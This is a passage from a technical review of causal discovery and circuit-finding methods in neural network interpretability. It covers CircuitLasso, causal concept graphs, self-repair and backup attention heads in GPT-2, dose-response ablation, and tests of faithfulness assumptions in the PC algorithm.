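| With integrated gradients | 0.54 | 1.65 | 85% | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 71% | 40% |

CircuitLasso misses 57% of the edges in the 16 circuits, and these missed edges make up 81% of its errors. The circuits have only 53 edges in total, so a graph with no edges would average 3.3 errors per circuit. CircuitLasso averages 2.3, which is a modest improvement. Determinism may contribute to the missed edges, but it can't fully explain them, because the two patching methods also miss at least half of the edges.

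The precision figures slightly understate CircuitLasso's performance because they assign a precision of zero to three tasks on which it reported no edges. If we pool all the tasks, about 76% of its reported edges are correct, which is close to the figure for patching with integrated gradients. CircuitLasso makes the same number of errors as that method on 12 tasks and more on the other four.

CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. With one more task included, it took 16 seconds on average, compared with 49 for patching with integrated gradients and 34 for the simpler version of patching. The extra task is to identify the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Judging from the published averages, CircuitLasso and patching with integrated gradients each made about 16 errors on this task, compared with 12 for the simpler version.

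Yin and colleagues consider spurious edges more of a problem in practice than missed ones. Which error matters more depends on the purpose. A short list of connections to investigate can be useful even if it omits many edges, but a missed edge could lead someone to conclude wrongly that one component cannot affect another.

They also applied CircuitLasso to autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Each layer has 32,768 features, far more than the number of sentences, so a regression can often fit a feature in the next layer perfectly in many different ways. The penalty determines which of these fits is selected.

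One arrow leads from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues regard this connection as spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry." Averaging over tokens makes this kind of error more likely, because it correlates features that respond to different words in a sentence.

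They also describe a path from a feature for eating to a later feature for hunger as apparently anti-causal, since people usually feel hungry before they eat. But features in a network do not have to follow the order of events in the world. An early layer can respond to "ate" and a later one can use that information to represent hunger.

Ablation provides some evidence that the selected features matter. When Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2, their circuits had similar circuit faithfulness to those from SHIFT, an intervention-based method. They also ablated individual edges, but by setting coefficients to zero in the regression model, which doesn't show which connections matter in GPT-2 itself.

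CircuitLasso can be useful without a correct causal graph. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession was strongly correlated with gender. For Gemma-2-9B, an uncorrected classifier was 70.8% accurate on balanced data. Removing gender-related features and retraining the classifier raised accuracy to 96.9% with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT. CircuitLasso took 125 seconds, and SHIFT took 1,056. This test used only the regression from one layer's features to the profession, so it provides no evidence about arrows between features.

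### Causal Concept Graphs

CircuitLasso at least looks for arrows in a direction that the network allows. The graphs by Meherab and colleagues each have 226 to 260 arrows among 64 features of one GPT-2 Medium layer, although features in the same layer cannot affect one another in a forward pass.

Shared causes are the most obvious source of the dependences. For example, an earlier word such as "contract" can activate both a law feature and a business feature. Two features can also overlap by definition if the autoencoder reads them from similar directions in the activation. Subtracting one feature from the activation and rerunning the autoencoder might then change the other, but the change would come from the overlap, not from a causal process inside GPT-2.

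The rule for selecting features adds another kind of dependence. The autoencoder has 256 features and keeps only the 13 largest values for each prompt, setting the rest to zero, so a strong value for one feature can push another out of the top 13. The average effect is small. If all the features were active equally often, the rule would give their on/off states an average correlation of −1/255. The effect could be much larger for two features that often compete for the last place. Training also penalises covariance between features, so the graph describes the correlations that remain despite this penalty.

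The directions of the arrows are no more informative. The method minimises squared error, so they may partly reflect which features have higher variance.

Meherab and colleagues evaluate the graphs with a Causal Fidelity Score, which they compute in the fitted linear model and not in GPT-2. If Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from feature i to feature j, setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by Wᵢⱼ times the activation of i. The measured effect of a feature is therefore just

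(average strength of its outgoing arrows) × (its total activation over all prompts).

The average covers only arrows with a strength above 0.01. For each of 20 pairs, the average for features with many outgoing arrows is divided by the average for randomly chosen features, and the ratio is limited to at most 10. The score is the mean of these ratios. Choosing features from the graphs gives an average score of 5.65, compared with 2.48 for choosing the features with the largest activations. But the same fitted graph is used both to select the features and to calculate their effects, so a high score does not show that the graph describes GPT-2.

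Another problem is that a random feature with no outgoing arrows has zero effect, so the ratio normally reaches the limit of 10 however strong or weak the selected feature's arrows are. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the limit for this reason and conclude that their score is a lower bound. Their proposed improvement, choosing only random features with outgoing arrows, could just as easily lower the score. If 40% of the random features had no arrows, for example, those pairs would contribute 4 of the score's 5.65 points.

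The reported random baseline, 1.03 for all three sets of questions, is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. If even 10% of features had no outgoing arrows, comparing random features with one another should give an average ratio of about 1.7 or more, because some of those ratios would reach the limit too.

The highest score, 5.77, came from LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions. Meherab and colleagues attribute the score to the dataset's clearer deductive structure. But they also report that its prompts contained almost no words, because the dataset stores the passages separately. If GPT-2 received only these prompts, the graph can't represent reasoning about the passages.

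The limitations they list include the linear model, the use of one layer, and the restriction to GPT-2 Medium. Their comparison with ROME, a method that locates where a model stores facts, uses a simplified version that ranks features by variance and omits ROME's interventions. An error in calculating correlations also undermined one of their ablation studies. They advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence, not a complete explanation. A more direct experiment would set a layer-12 feature to zero in GPT-2 itself and record how features in later layers change.

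## Components that cancel or replace one another

Ablating a component of the network gives better evidence than fitting a graph to the network's activations, but the result can still mislead. Removing an important component may barely change the output, either because another component was working against it or because another takes its place.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the correct next token. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 70% of that amount, or 1.4, so together they add 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use an example like this to show that "how much does the head matter?" has more than one answer. McGrath and colleagues define three:

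- The total effect is what happens when we change the head's output and let everything after it respond. If we set the head to zero, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 0.6.
- The direct effect is what happens when we change the head's output but hold every other component at its original value. The logit falls by 2.
- The indirect effect is what happens when we leave the head alone but give the other components the values they would have had after the change. The logit rises by 1.4.

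Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they need not do so when components interact.

Ablating a component normally measures its total effect. A researcher can estimate its direct effect without ablation, because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. The researcher converts the component's output into logits while holding fixed the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Only components at the last position in the text can affect the next token directly, because an attention head has to carry information forward from earlier positions.

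Papers on activation patching often call a component's total effect an "indirect effect". The measurement is the same, but these papers treat the change of prompt as the cause and the component as the route, while McGrath and colleagues treat the component as the cause.

### Cancellation and backup

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to illustrate the two ways an ablation can have zero effect. In both, the prompt supplies a number u, a component x copies it, and the output is y = x + f, where f is the response of a later component.

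- In cancellation, which they call erasure, f = −x.
- In backup, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Setting x to zero leaves the output y unchanged in both models. With cancellation y stays at 0, and with backup y stays at u.

The two models differ in the data we would record without intervening. Under cancellation, y is always 0, so it is independent of x even though two routes connect them. This violates faithfulness in the same way as the exercise example. Under backup, y equals x on every prompt, so the two are as dependent as they can be. A misleading ablation is not itself a violation of faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns independences in data from the intact system.

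An output can depend strongly, in the statistical sense, on a component whose ablation has little effect. Suppose two components each detect whether a prompt mentions Mary, and the output is on if either detector is on. Half the prompts mention her, each detector is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. This model satisfies faithfulness, and the output depends strongly on each detector. When the first detector is on, the output is always on, and when that detector is off, the output is on 18% of the time. But among prompts that mention Mary, ablating one detector lowers the share with the output on only from 99% to 90%. Ablating both lowers it to zero, a loss of 99 percentage points, compared with 18 for the two separate losses added together.

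Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this problem overdetermination and traces it to the theory of causation behind most interpretability experiments. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. When both detectors are on, each is sufficient to produce the output, so the output does not depend on either in this sense. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will therefore miss both. Lewis recognised that such dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation.

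The missing 81 points in the example come from an interaction between the two detectors. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard estimate from activation patching always mixes a component's own effect with such interactions. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, components whose importance depends on the state of others either seem to do nothing or look more important than they are. Neither changing the estimator nor grouping components differently reliably solves the problem, because each fails in a different, predictable way.

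A dormant backup is a borderline case. If the primary component never fails on any recorded prompt, the arrow from the backup to the output produces no dependence in the data, and PC would delete it. This violates faithfulness for those prompts, but the dependence would reappear if the data included prompts on which the primary component fails.

We can tell cancellation from backup by ablating only the later component. The output changes a lot if that component was cancelling another, and little or not at all if it was a backup.

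Cancellation in real networks is usually partial. In the example with the head and the neuron, the total effect is 30% of the direct effect, so the data can still satisfy faithfulness, but the dependence is weaker and harder to detect.

### Self-repair in language models

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for an ablation. Kevin Wang and colleagues found an early case in 2022, when they mapped the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John at the shop. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads that had seemed unimportant, which they named backup name movers, copied the name instead. Two further heads, the negative name movers, normally cancel part of the name movers' effect by reducing the model's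 preference for the correct name, and they did this less after the ablation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor networks with spare components. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary when they found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. They named this the Hydra effect.

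They also found that late MLP layers tended to lower the logit of the preferred answer, counteracting the attention layer that promoted it. The MLP layers lowered the logit less when that attention layer was removed. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in several model families, on ordinary text like that used for pretraining. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect minus the drop in the output when that head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the output drops by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

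Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. It also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and it sometimes overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Part of the compensation after an ablation comes from the final normalisation, which involves neither backup nor cancellation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and we ablate a head with a direct effect of 0.5, which leaves 14.5. The head's output usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it also makes the stream smaller. If normalisation then scales everything up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, but only as a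 rough indication, because the ratio is unstable from token to token.

Another part comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that backups may exist because each layer refines a provisional answer in the residual stream. A head able to copy the name would then do so only if no earlier head had already copied it. In support, they note that the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, and that these heads start to do so in the indirect-object task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, heads that perform some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against this explanation.

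### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method for finding backups and tested it on the same GPT-2 circuit. They measured the margin between the logits of the correct name and the other name, which is 2.57 in the intact model. The table shows how much this margin shrinks when heads are set to zero, first separately and then together.

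| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers lowers the margin by only 0.28, or about a tenth. Removing them together with their backups lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses, the same pattern we saw with the two detectors. Even then, about half the margin remains, so these eleven heads are not the only ones that can produce the right answer.

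The method needs a known set of primary components, here the three name movers. It scores every other head as follows:

1. Ablate the head alone and measure how much the model's output changes. The measure covers all possible next tokens and gives more weight to the likely ones.
2. Restore the head and ablate all the primary components together.
3. Keep them ablated, ablate the head as well, and measure how much the output changes from step 2.
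4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3.

The score measures how much more a head matters once the primary components are gone. Backups therefore score high, while a head that matters equally with or without those components scores zero, however important it is.

Gong and colleagues use a toy model to argue that the second condition is necessary. In simplified form, the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary components work and 0 when they don't, and b is a backup with the value 1. In the intact model, ablating b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, as would be true of a component with no connection to the output. But when q is 0, the output equals b. So no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the backup from a disconnected component.

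They evaluated the method by how well it ranked the eight documented backups among the 141 remaining heads. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
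| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The ranking depended on removing the right heads. When the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads at similar depths, which did similar damage, AUC fell to about 0.40. Even the ranking with an AUC of 0.941 had errors near the top, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

The backups also sustained the answer. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the ablation. The margin fell by 0.57 more than it had when only the name movers were ablated.

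Evidence from other circuits is weaker, partly because nobody has listed their backups. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of how much each head repaired, in twelve tests on four kinds of heads. The rank correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the main heads for a copying task together with ten heads chosen by their method. This did 6.7 times as much damage on average as removing the main heads with ten random ones. Choosing the ten heads by the best gradient-based score, which uses only the intact model, did slightly more damage, at 6.9 times.

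### The dose law

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until an ablation activates them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components always respond to the ablated one in the same way, and that ablation only makes this visible.

They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried just over half of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, the researchers varied it by degrees. If they set a core neuron to the value v, the dose is

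λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement being tested. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

On this scale, the effects of ordinary ablation can be unpredictable. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond replacing "true" with "false". On the false statement the dose is +2, which doubles the evidence for "false". The ablation therefore pushes the model towards "false" in both cases instead of removing the information. Replacing the neuron's value with its average works better because the dose is then close to zero on average, but it can still be extreme for pairs with similar values. The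 largest dose in Ahmad and colleagues' data had a magnitude of 5.1.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in the same way, and recorded how much the margin fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes through routes other than the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core's signal. The component counteracts the signal if γ is negative and passes it on if γ is positive.

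One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 has own = −0.195 and γ = −0.653, which gives the following contributions:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | −0.195 − 0.653 = −0.848 |
| 0 | At the midpoint | −0.195 |
| −1 | At the partner's value | −0.195 + 0.653 = 0.458 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the margin by 0.848. When the core's signal disappears, the neuron lowers the margin by only 0.195. A researcher running an ablation study would record an improvement of 0.653 and call it self-repair, although γ has not changed. At a dose of −1, the core favours the wrong verdict, so the neuron supports the right one by opposing the core. The line is only approximate, since it predicts that the neuron switches from harming to helping at a dose of −0.30, while the measured switch is at about −0.42.

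Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 components they tested follow the law, and that 52 of the 68 oppose the signal. They counted a component as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, which doesn't test whether its response is a straight line. To test that, they fitted a line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two doses in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They acknowledge that a curve through the same three doses predicted the new results considerably better. So the response is smooth and roughly linear between −1 and 1, and it levels off beyond −1.

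The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion that oppose the signal may not hold for components in general.

The weights also give some indication of γ before any experiment. Components whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have a γ that is larger in magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment does not predict the sign of γ.

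### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the dose scale to two of GPT-2's name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far was −0.89, for a negative name mover. The next steepest was −0.13, for a backup name mover.

Gong and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the backups were not dormant. The table gives the direct effect of each group of heads on the margin before and after the researchers removed the name movers.

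| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model. Their contribution rose by 1.11 after the ablation, while that of the other heads rose by 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from outside the documented backups. Before the ablation, the other heads had a net effect against the correct name, and a reduction in that effect probably explains much of their gain.

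The response was also gradual. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. If the backups all switched on at one critical point, we would expect little change before it and a jump afterwards. But these are averages over several heads and many prompts, so they could still rise smoothly if each head switched on at a different point on each prompt. The same objection applies to Ahmad and colleagues' lines.

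The backups could also be detected in the intact model. Without ablating anything, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers, and identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93. The toy model proves that scores based on a head's own importance would miss a perfectly dormant backup, but the backups in GPT-2 are not perfectly dormant, and comparing heads with one another reveals most of them.

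However, a negative slope does not establish opposition. In Mistral, one component in layer 22 has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so it contributes 0.219 to the correct verdict in the intact model and 0.302 when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues class it as a counterweight, but it can fairly be described as a partly active backup, because it supports the correct verdict in both cases and does so more strongly when the core fails. Identifying opposition also requires checking whether the component's contribution in the intact model, own + γ, is negative.

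Weakening the primary component very slightly on individual prompts could distinguish between the two accounts. A component with a fixed response should change in proportion to the weakening, while a dormant one should not change until the primary component has failed badly enough. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their explanation would be wrong for any component that barely responds in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation, and they don't rule out such components in other settings.

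Another useful test is to ablate the name movers and then hold different groups of heads at their original outputs. Holding the documented backups fixed caused a drop of 0.57. Gong and colleagues also held fixed eight heads chosen by how much their direct effect changed, which caused a drop of 1.62. This set repeatedly included the strongest negative name mover, which suggests that reduced opposition from the negative name movers matters more than the backups do. But the set also contained other heads, so the experiment needs repeating with only the negative name movers held fixed.

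For the indirect-object circuit, a standing response fits the evidence better than dormancy. Researchers can detect a standing response with small interventions on an intact network, but its constant opposition makes causal discovery from recorded activations harder by weakening the dependences that PC has to detect.

### When effects do not carry along a chain

Mueller's second argument is that in a circuit with several steps, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. This is another case of cancellation, because the boulder creates the threat and also prompts the action that averts it.

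Mueller cites conditions which guarantee that if C depends on B and B depends on A, then C depends on A. One set requires that A can bring about every possible value of B, and that every route from A to C passes through B. Single neurons, heads and sparse autoencoder features will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components influence each of them and many routes bypass them. The whole residual stream forms such a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as one variable.

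Mueller concludes that we should not expect dependence to be transitive in neural networks by default. This is a sensible warning, although a chain can still transmit an effect even when transitivity isn't guaranteed. With continuous activations, an effect of exactly zero would be as unusual as an exact cancellation. The more common problem is an effect too small to pass the researcher's threshold.

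Many methods for finding circuits keep a component only if ablating it changes the model's output by more than a set threshold, so they can miss components that build an intermediate result. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had identified a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but its circuit contained nothing leading into that feature. Mueller reran the same method but measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's output. The new circuit contained layer-0 features for particular numbers, layer-1 features for sequences of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing sequences.

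The new circuit also contained a feature for numbers inside citations, which probably reflects the texts in the sample more than the way the model counts. Keeping every local effect would add many more such features and make the graph too large to read. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some local effects when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise, and only effects on the output when the aim is to edit or prune the model.

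## Testing the assumptions

Tench and Demeester remark that the assumptions behind many discovery algorithms are frequently impossible to verify in practice. Researchers can still test parts of them, but a surprising result rarely shows which assumption is wrong. Suppose a large study finds that exercise and weight loss are independent, although everyone expected exercise to matter. At least four explanations could fit this result. Exercise may have no effect. It may have two effects that cancel, which violates faithfulness. An unmeasured cause such as stress may offset a real effect, which violates both faithfulness and causal sufficiency. Or weight loss may also change how much people exercise, and the two effects may cancel as they did for foxes and rabbits, which violates both faithfulness and acyclicity.

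### Detectable and undetectable failures

Faithfulness relates the data to the true graph, which the researcher doesn't know. But the researcher can test one of its consequences, that the d-separations of some acyclic graph match the independences exactly. Zhang and Spirtes call a failure of faithfulness detectable if no acyclic graph matches the independences, and undetectable if a false graph does. The failure in the exercise example is undetectable because the false graph X → Z ← Y matches the independences exactly.

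This classification assumes the Markov condition and causal sufficiency. Zhang and Spirtes concede that someone who doubts the Markov condition can conclude only that either that condition or faithfulness is false.

They then separate two parts of faithfulness that PC relies on:

- **Adjacency faithfulness** means that two variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whatever else we hold fixed. PC needs this to delete edges.
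- **Orientation faithfulness** is about trios X – A – Y with no edge between X and Y. If A is a collider, X and Y must be dependent given any set that includes A. If A is not a collider, they must be dependent given any set that leaves A out. PC needs this to direct edges.

If adjacency faithfulness holds, every failure of orientation faithfulness is detectable. PC finds the right edges. Suppose two variables X and Y are both adjacent to A but not to each other. The Markov condition guarantees that some set separates X from Y, and that set excludes A if A is a collider and includes it otherwise. If orientation faithfulness fails, a set of the opposite kind also separates them. The researcher then finds that some separating sets include A and others don't, which is impossible for a distribution that is faithful to an acyclic graph.

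### The conservative rule

Suppose that

A = 0.5X + noise

B = 0.5X + noise

Y = 0.8A − 0.8B + noise

where X and the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The graph is a square, with X → A → Y along one side and X → B → Y along the other. One extra unit of X adds 0.4 to Y through A and takes away 0.4 through B.

| Held fixed | Partial correlation of X and Y | Does the set include A? |
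|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| A | −0.27 | Yes |
| B | 0.27 | No |
| A and B | 0 | Yes |

The Markov condition implies the zero in the last row, and the cancellation produces the zero in the first row. PC stops at the first row, deletes the edge between X and Y, and directs X → A ← Y because A was not in the separating set. It also finds that A and B are independent given X, so it directs A → Y ← B. The edge between A and Y then has an arrowhead at both ends, so the result depends on how the software resolves the conflict.

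The conservative version of PC finds edges in the same way but is more careful about directing them. For each trio X – A – Y with no edge between X and Y, it does the following:

1. Test X and Y for independence given every subset of X's neighbours and every subset of Y's neighbours.
2. If A is in none of the sets that separate them, direct X → A ← Y.
3. If A is in all of those sets, record that A is not a collider.
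4. If A is in some but not others, mark the trio as ambiguous.

Here it marks X – A – Y and X – B – Y as ambiguous, keeps A → Y ← B and leaves the other two edges undirected, which gives the correct equivalence class. It also marks the terrorist example as ambiguous, because the dog bite and the explosion are independent whether or not the triggering hand is held fixed.

An ambiguous mark does not show which assumption failed. Suppose a disease X affects only foxes (A), grass Y affects only rabbits (B), and the two populations affect each other linearly. Disease and grass are independent, both unconditionally and given both populations. PC keeps an edge between grass and foxes because no set separates them, so the conservative rule marks X – A – Y as ambiguous. Here acyclicity fails, and no effects cancel. Other independences can help distinguish the two cases, since A and B are independent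 given X in the square but always dependent in the loop.

Ramsey and Spirtes (2012, originally 2006) report in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* that the conservative version of PC ran almost as fast as PC in simulations and drew significantly fewer false arrowheads. The conservative version helps even when faithfulness holds, because a sample may be too small to show whether a variable is a collider. Zhang and Spirtes add that, if the edges are correct, it can orient one wrongly only when a test rejects a true independence, an error whose rate a researcher can control. PC can also orient an edge wrongly when a test misses a weak dependence, and no fixed sample size rules that out.

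The rule can be used with groups of variables, such as all the neurons in a layer. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) shows that adjacency faithfulness carries over from single variables to groups, so failures inside a group don't matter. It also notes that the conservative rule does not mark non-local failures, such as a chain of four variables whose two ends happen to be independent. Zhang and Spirtes note that PC still recovers this chain correctly.

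### Why triangles hide failures

The exercise example escapes detection because its three variables are all joined to one another. Suppose we also record M, the calories that people absorb, and food Z affects weight only through M:

M = Z + noise

Y = 0.6X − 1.2M + noise

The two routes from exercise X to weight loss Y still cancel, so PC deletes the edge between them and returns the chain X – Z – M – Y. But this chain implies that X and Y are independent given Z, whereas their partial correlation given Z is 0.32 if the noise terms have variance 1. Zhang and Spirtes make the same point about contraceptive pills and thrombosis, with blood flow as the extra step.

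They also prove that every undetectable failure involves a triangle if the Markov condition and minimality hold. G denotes the true graph, and H denotes the false graph that fits the data.

1. Every independence that G implies holds in the data, so H implies it as well.
2. G therefore has all of H's edges. If it lacked one, some set would make the two variables independent, and H could not fit the data.
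3. Because of minimality, H cannot simply be equivalent to G with some arrows deleted. The two graphs must disagree about a collider in some trio P – Q – R, where H has no edge between P and R.
4. If G had no edge between P and R either, it would imply an independence that the data lack. G must therefore join them, which completes a triangle. But P and R are independent given some set, so the direct edge and the route through Q offset each other.

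Turning this theorem into a practical test is harder. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016), Spirtes and Zhang provided a theoretical analysis but no experiments for a later algorithm that relaxes both parts of faithfulness.

Sparse graphs have few triangles, so most failures of faithfulness in them are detectable in principle. Transformers have many, because the residual stream lets almost any three components in different layers form a triangle. Determinism is a further problem, since Zhang and Spirtes regard minimality as reasonable only when no variable determines another. Unfaithfulness in a network is therefore hard to detect from recorded activations alone.

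### Testing the independences that a graph implies

We can check a proposed graph more directly by testing whether it satisfies the Markov condition. For each variable, we test whether it is independent, given its parents, of everything that is neither its parent nor its effect. This would detect PC's mistakes with the staircase light and the country example, because both graphs imply independences that are plainly false. But the false exercise graph would pass the test, because the only independence it implies is true.

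The number of failed tests is hard to interpret by itself. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, found that up to 20% of the independences implied by a true graph could fail in simulations, even after standard corrections for multiple testing. They therefore compare the graph with shuffled versions of itself:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences fail in the data.
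2. Shuffle the variable names among the nodes and count again. The shuffled graph has the same shape, so it implies equally many independences, with conditioning sets of the same sizes.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 1,000.
4. Find the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original. If this share is above 5%, the original is not significantly better than random, and they reject it.

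Before rejecting a graph, the method checks whether it could have passed. The variables in the river graph R → L → C can be shuffled in six ways, two of which keep L in the middle and so imply the same independence. A third of the shuffles therefore do as well as the original, however good the data are. For the grill graph, the share is 2 in 24, or 8%, which is still too high for a test at the 5% level. The method needs graphs whose independences are implied by a smaller share of their shuffles.

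Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three real datasets with generally accepted graphs.

| Data | Variables | Records | Implied independences that failed | Shuffled graphs that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling | 11 | 853 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Car fuel consumption | 6 | 398 | 50% | 0% |
| Cloud microservices | 39 | 432 | 22% | 0% |

All three graphs passed, although half the independences failed in the car data. The microservices are the closest parallel to a neural network. Their graph came from the record of which service calls which, with the arrows reversed because a slow service delays the services that call it. Although these calls were known, more than a fifth of the independences implied by the graph failed. Eulig and colleagues list hidden common causes, complex interactions and errors in the tests as possible reasons.

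Passing the test is weak evidence that a graph is correct, because the graph only has to do better than random graphs. On simulated data, graphs failed reliably once they had about 1.5 errors for every true edge, so a graph with fewer errors could pass and still be badly wrong. The test is also partly circular for graphs produced by the PC algorithm, because PC selects edges to fit the same independences that the test checks.

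Eulig and colleagues do not count missing dependences as errors, because either a wrong graph or an unfaithful distribution could cause them. Their comparison still partly accounts for them. All the shuffled graphs imply the same number of independences, so a graph that gets more of these wrong must also leave more of the real independences unexplained.

### Comparing graphs learned from different variables

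Another test checks whether an algorithm gives consistent results on different sets of variables. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, run the algorithm on all the variables and then on smaller subsets. They compare the graph learned from each subset with what the full graph implies for that subset. If the algorithm's assumptions hold and there is enough data, the two should agree.

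Comparing the graphs PC learns from different sets of variables can expose a cancellation inside a triangle. From exercise, food and weight loss, PC learns that weight loss affects food. Suppose some people also received a drug at random, and the drug increases weight loss. The drug is independent of food, and both affect weight loss, so from food, weight loss and the drug, PC learns food → weight loss ← drug. The two graphs have opposite arrows between food and weight loss, so they can't both be right. Faller and colleagues construct a similar contradiction.

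Again, more than one assumption could be at fault. A hidden common cause of food and weight loss would produce the same contradiction, as it did for "goal" and "referee". Given all four variables, FCI would output food ↔ weight loss, the edge that represents a hidden common cause, which is false here because food does affect weight.

Faller and colleagues tested their score on 100 simulated datasets that met the assumptions of an algorithm called RCD, which allows for hidden common causes. Many of the learned graphs were still incompatible, presumably because the samples were finite. Datasets with more incompatibility also tended to have more errors in the full graph (partial correlation 0.52, adjusting for the density of the true graph). When they used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they chose the better one for 68% of the datasets and the worse one for 28%.

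That makes the score useful for choosing a method, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. An algorithm that always ordered the variables by entropy (how unpredictable they are) and drew every possible edge would never produce conflicting graphs. Conversely, an algorithm can return the true graph for all the variables and still return a graph that conflicts with it for some subset.

### Testing lists of pairwise claims

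Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, extend this idea to lists of claims about pairs of variables, such as those researchers elicit from language models. They use one score for claims about the size of effects and another for yes-or-no claims.

The score for sizes assumes linear effects and an acyclic order. Put the claimed total effects in a matrix A, with ones on the diagonal. Exactly one linear model over all the variables then agrees with every claim, and its direct effects are

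Γ = I − A⁻¹.

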